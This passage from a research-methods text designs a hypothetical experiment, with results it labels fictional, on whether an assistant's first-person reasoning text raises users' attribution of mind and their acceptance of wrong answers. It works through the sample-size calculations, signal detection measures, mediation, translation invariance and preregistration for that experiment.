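The study in this section would vary the wait and the panel's wording separately while all participants judged the same answers, which none of the experiments described so far did. The study is hypothetical, and its results are fictional. It would test whether first-person thinking text leads users to attribute more of a mind to a model, and whether it also leads them to accept more wrong answers.

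### Four versions of one assistant

Participants get 16 either-or questions that most people find hard, such as whether Rome or New York is farther north. An assistant answers each one in two sentences, and the participant accepts or rejects the answer. Eight of the answers are wrong. Each participant waits the same time for every answer, either 2 or 10 seconds, and sees one of two panels during the wait, which makes four groups.

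Rome is slightly farther north than New York. Suppose the assistant wrongly answers, "New York is farther north. Its winters are much colder than Rome's." One panel shows only a status line, "Comparing the two cities". The other shows first-person reasoning: "I need to work out which city is farther north. I notice that New York has much colder winters than Rome. Wait, let me check that. Yes, I'm going with New York." Few people can read that reasoning in 2 seconds, so both panels stay open above the answer.

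The team writes all the answers beforehand, so everyone judges the same texts and the delays are exact. Tan and colleagues had to exclude people because their live model sometimes responded late. The team writes a right and a wrong answer to each question and randomly chooses which one each participant sees. Otherwise the wrong answers might fall on the harder questions. Both panels have the same animation and delays, so neither can explain a difference between the panels, as they could when Cox and colleagues compared a panel with no panel. Like Palod and colleagues, the team pays for each correct judgment, which gives people a reason to think about the answers.

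The design still leaves two other possible explanations for any effect of the first-person text. The text is much longer than the status line, so it may look more thorough. It also gives readers more information. The remark about winters is in the answer too, but the claim to have checked something appears only in the panel, and a reader could reasonably give that claim some weight.

A third panel could deal with both problems by giving the same reasoning in impersonal form: "The task is to establish which city is farther north. New York has much colder winters than Rome. Second check of the comparison. Result: New York." If people still responded more strongly to the first-person version, the wording would be the likely cause. If a team can't include every condition, this panel is more useful than the second delay, because the main question is about wording.

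Tan and colleagues ran three pilots with 80 people in total, partly to check that participants could tell the delays apart. A pilot for this study should also check that people judge the answers somewhat better than chance, because if everyone is guessing, no panel can make their judgment worse.

### What to ask first

Participants complete the IDAQ, which measures their general disposition to anthropomorphise, a week before they use the assistant. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* classifies this questionnaire as a measure of a lasting trait, so scores should change little in a week. The gap gives participants time to forget the questions, such as whether cars have free will.

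In the main session, participants make their judgments first, because considering whether the assistant has intentions might change how they read its next answer. They also say how sure they are of each judgment, but don't learn whether they were right until the end, because catching the assistant in a mistake would probably lower their opinion of its mind. After the judgments, they rate the assistant's mental capacities and then complete a short humanlikeness scale. The humanlikeness scale is vaguer, so it follows the specific questions to keep a general impression of "humanlike" from influencing ratings of planning or memory.

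Asking about consciousness can also give participants the idea. In the ten-country study, most people rated the chatbot as conscious, but hardly anyone mentioned consciousness in their own words. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the rating questions may have primed people to agree. A participant who has spent 15 minutes thinking about cities and rivers may never have wondered whether the assistant was conscious, and a scale from 1 to 7 implies that a high rating is a reasonable answer.

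In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) uses the term "conformist affirmation" for when a respondent gives the answer that seems expected but doesn't rely on it in their own thinking. He considers it one of ten attitudes that people can express with the same words. Others include playing along for fun, treating the chatbot as conscious just in case, and actually believing that it is conscious.

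All groups answer the same questions, so suggestion from the questions alone cannot produce a difference between the panels. But the strength of that suggestion can depend on the panel. Someone who has read "I notice" 16 times has more to draw on when asked about consciousness, even if they had not considered it before. The difference between the groups would then show how people answer when asked, and perhaps not what they thought while using the assistant.

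The team can limit the problem by asking about planning and remembering before consciousness and feelings, and by offering "not sure" as an answer. It can also print definitions, as the survey in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) did by defining sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering" on every page that used the word. A definition of consciousness would help with people who take "conscious" to mean "responsive". A question about whether the assistant gets hungry would help identify people who agree with everything.

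Participants finish by answering an open question about what they had in mind when they rated whether the assistant can think. Because they have already done the ratings, their answers can't show whether they would have mentioned consciousness unprompted. To test this, a small extra group could skip the ratings and describe the assistant right after the judgments.

### How many people?

The calculation starts from the smallest effect worth detecting. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations is realistic, since Tan and colleagues found about that much from delay, and a reasoning summary raised trust by about as much in the law-school problems. For two equal groups, the usual threshold of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d, each group needs

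n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / 0.09 ≈ 175

A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all studies would miss it by chance. Adding 0.84 standard errors to the true effect raises the chance of detecting it to 80%. By comparison, a study with two groups of 80, about the size in the delay experiment, would detect an effect of 0.3 slightly less than half the time.

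The team needs 175 people for each panel, not for each of the four groups, because the comparison between panels uses everyone who saw each panel, whatever the delay. The comparison between delays uses the same 350 people.

Ratings also contain noise, such as a misread question or a careless click. Noise spreads the answers out without moving the groups further apart, so the difference looks smaller relative to the spread. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, show that this affects comparisons between groups as well as between individuals. If a scale has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance reflects real differences between people, an effect of 0.3 shrinks to 0.3 × √0.8 ≈ 0.27, and the calculation becomes

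n = 15.7 / (0.09 × 0.8) ≈ 218

A reliability of 0.8 is a reasonable guess, since the Godspeed anthropomorphism scale had alphas of 0.84 and 0.86 in the two weeks of *Connect With Me*. The correction is only necessary if 0.3 is the effect without measurement noise. Published effects already reflect that noise, so a team that takes its 0.3 from them could stay at 175. Using 218 adds a safety margin and brings the total to 436.

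This is the number of people needed after exclusions. In their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues excluded about 1,200 people, most of them for failing an attention check, and kept 2,400. At that rate, the team running this study would have to recruit about 650 people, and more if some don't return for the second session.

If the rates at which individuals accept wrong answers have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, which is plausible when each person sees eight wrong answers, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 6 points with 218 people per panel. Visible reasoning raised agreement by 4 points in the hiring experiment, and detecting an effect of that size here would take about 520 people per panel.

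### The price of an interaction

The team may also want to know whether first-person text has a larger effect after a long wait, when people might take the pause for deliberation. This is an interaction, a difference between two differences. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman explains why estimating one requires a much larger sample. The estimate combines four averages, each from only a quarter of the sample, and their errors add up. Its standard error is therefore twice that of the simple comparison between panels, and matching that comparison's precision takes four times as many people.

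If the text adds 0.3 standard deviations on average, an interaction of the same size would mean, for example, that it adds 0.45 after 10 seconds and 0.15 after 2 seconds. The study needs about 1,744 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this interaction. With 436, the chance is about 29%. For an interaction half as large, which Gelman considers more reasonable to expect, the study needs nearly 7,000 people, 16 times the original 436.

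The team therefore plans the study for the panels and treats the interaction as exploratory. It should also not claim an interaction just because one effect is significant and the other is not, a shortcut that the statistics blog Data Colada describes as very common. The two effects could be almost the same size, with one just reaching significance and the other just missing it.

### Analysing the fictional results

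Suppose the study produces these averages:

| Panel and delay | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Planning and thinking (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status line, 2 seconds | 69 | 49 | 4.1 |
| Status line, 10 seconds | 71 | 51 | 4.3 |
| First person, 2 seconds | 77 | 58 | 4.5 |
| First person, 10 seconds | 79 | 62 | 4.7 |

Averaged over the delays, the first-person text raises the capacity rating from 4.2 to 4.6, or about 0.3 standard deviations (SD = 1.3). It raises acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 60%, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 14 points for the difference. The increase is 9 points after a short wait and 11 after a long one, but the interval for that 2-point interaction runs from about −7 to +11, too wide to show whether the length of the wait changes the text's effect.

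The text raised acceptance of wrong answers, but also of right ones. Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons. It assumes that each answer strikes a person as more or less plausible, and that they accept it if it passes a personal cut-off. Sensitivity (d′) measures how much more plausible right answers seem than wrong ones. Bias (c) measures how strict the cut-off is, with negative values for people who tend to accept. If H is the share of right answers accepted and F the share of wrong ones,

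d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, illustrate the need for two measures with radiologists who classified the same X-rays differently, partly because some called an image abnormal more readily than others. Overall accuracy mixes this readiness with the ability to tell abnormal images from normal ones. The share of right answers accepted likewise mixes users' readiness to accept an answer with their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

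| Panel | H | F | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status line | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 | 60% |
| First person | 78% | 60% | 0.52 | −0.51 | 59% |

In this fictional example, the text made people more willing to accept any answer but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. False trust would barely reflect this change, rising from 41.7% to 43.5%. If the text had raised only the acceptance of wrong answers, from 50% to 60%, sensitivity would have fallen to 0.27. That would be a more serious finding, because a general warning to be careful might shift people's cut-off for accepting answers but wouldn't restore their ability to spot errors.

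The same formulas help determine whether the traces in Palod and colleagues' exam study informed people or only persuaded them. A trace that only persuaded people would change bias but not sensitivity. Based on the published acceptance rates, sensitivity was 0.16 with the answer alone and 0.57 with the trace, while bias went from −0.18 to −0.39, so the trace apparently both informed and persuaded people. Arguments for and against raised sensitivity to 0.54 and left bias almost unchanged at −0.19. With about 25 people per group, all of these values are very uncertain.

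A shift towards acceptance can help. If the fictional assistant were right 90% of the time, the first-person text would raise the accuracy of people's judgments from 68% to 74%. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection on ten datasets in which people received advice from an AI, for example on skin cancer or fake videos. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, the person switched only 34% of the time. These people would have done better with a more lenient cut-off. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same formulas to people who check AI-assisted work, and treats over-reliance as a cut-off that is too lenient for the stakes.

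A participant who accepts all eight right answers has H = 1, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of answers accepted and 1 to the total, which gives 8.5 / 9 = 0.94. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) instead recommends a multilevel model, which analyses all the judgments together and allows for differences between people. The formulas also assume that right and wrong answers vary equally in plausibility. Researchers can test this assumption with the ratings of how sure people were, but not with accept-or-reject judgments alone.

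### Does perceived mind explain the effect?

The fictional text raised both the capacity ratings and the acceptance of wrong answers, so it is tempting to conclude that people accepted more because they saw more of a mind. A mediation analysis would seem to confirm this. Suppose that, among people who saw the same panel, those whose capacity rating was one standard deviation higher accepted 6 more wrong answers in 100. The text raised the ratings by 0.3 standard deviations, so the estimated path through perceived mind is

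0.3 × 6 ≈ 2 points

or about a fifth of the 10-point effect.

As in the experiment with the three videos, the ratings were not randomly assigned, so a trusting person could score high on both measures regardless of the panel condition. The order of the questions adds another problem, because participants rated the assistant after judging its answers. Someone who had accepted 14 of 16 answers had reason to think the assistant capable, so acceptance may have raised the ratings. Asking for the ratings first would prevent this but might change the judgments.

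A better test needs to manipulate perceived mind separately from the status line. In a second experiment, everyone sees the status line, but half first watch Chen and colleagues' companion video, which raised people's capacity ratings. If perceived mind accounted for the whole 10-point effect, a video that raised the ratings by 0.3 standard deviations should also raise acceptance of wrong answers by about 10 points. The experiment would need 436 people to detect that increase. If perceived mind accounted for only 2 points, the experiment would need over 4,000 people.

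The second experiment could therefore rule out perceived mind as the main explanation, but probably not as a minor one. Even a clear increase could come from something else in the video, such as its friendly tone.

### Running the study in other languages

A translated questionnaire may not measure the same thing as the original. The German word "bewusst" can mean "conscious" but also "deliberate", so a German participant might agree more readily that an assistant is "bewusst". Researchers can catch some of these problems by translating the items back into English, and others by asking people in interviews to explain their answers.

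Researchers then test for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same view give the same answers on average, whatever their language. They compare factor analyses across languages in three steps. First, the same items must group together in each language. Second, the items must have equal loadings, so that a given difference in people's views changes an item's rating by the same amount in each language. Third, the items must have equal intercepts, the ratings expected from people with the same underlying view. If Germans rate "bewusst" half a point higher than Americans with the same opinion rate "conscious", the third step fails, and researchers who compared the two averages would mistake a translation problem for a cultural difference.

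The comparison between panels is safer because that half-point would affect both German groups equally and cancel out. To compare the size of the panel's effect between countries, the team needs equal loadings but not equal intercepts.

Invariance can also fail between panels in a single language. People who have read "I think" many times may take "the assistant thinks" as a description of what the panel shows. If ratings for thinking rose but those for planning and remembering stayed the same, the text might have changed what participants understood by "thinks" rather than how much of a mind they attributed to the assistant.

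The panel also needs translating, which may be harder. Spanish speakers usually leave out "I" but show the first person in the verb ending. Japanese speakers often leave out the subject too, but their verbs don't mark person, so a natural translation could lose much of the contrast between first-person and impersonal text.

### If the panels make no difference

Suppose instead that the capacity ratings differ by only 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.6. This alone doesn't show that the text has no effect. An equivalence test can show that any effect is too small to matter, provided the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within limits set beforehand. With 218 people per panel, the interval would run from about −0.11 to +0.21, which rules out an effect of 0.3 but not one of 0.2.

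If the true effect is zero, the study would need about 430 people per panel to have an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 0.2. For acceptance rates, limits in percentage points are easier to understand. Berger and colleagues, for example, treated differences in accuracy of up to one point as practically irrelevant.

The text may also have no effect because nobody read it. At the very end of the study, the team asks participants what the panel contained. The team reports the share who remember but keeps everyone in the main analysis. People may remember "Wait, let me check that" more easily than a status line, so excluding those who forgot would make the groups no longer comparable.

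The team decides all this before collecting data and files the plan with a public registry. The plan specifies the average of the planning and thinking items as the main rating, and acceptance of wrong answers as the main behaviour. It also fixes the sample size, the exclusion rules, the equivalence limits and the exact statistical model. The team labels the interaction as exploratory. If the team wants to claim success when either main outcome is significant, it should halve the threshold to 0.025 for each, which raises the required sample from 218 to about 264 people per panel. Before recruiting anyone, the team should check on the registry's page that the upload worked, because it failed in the six-country experiment.
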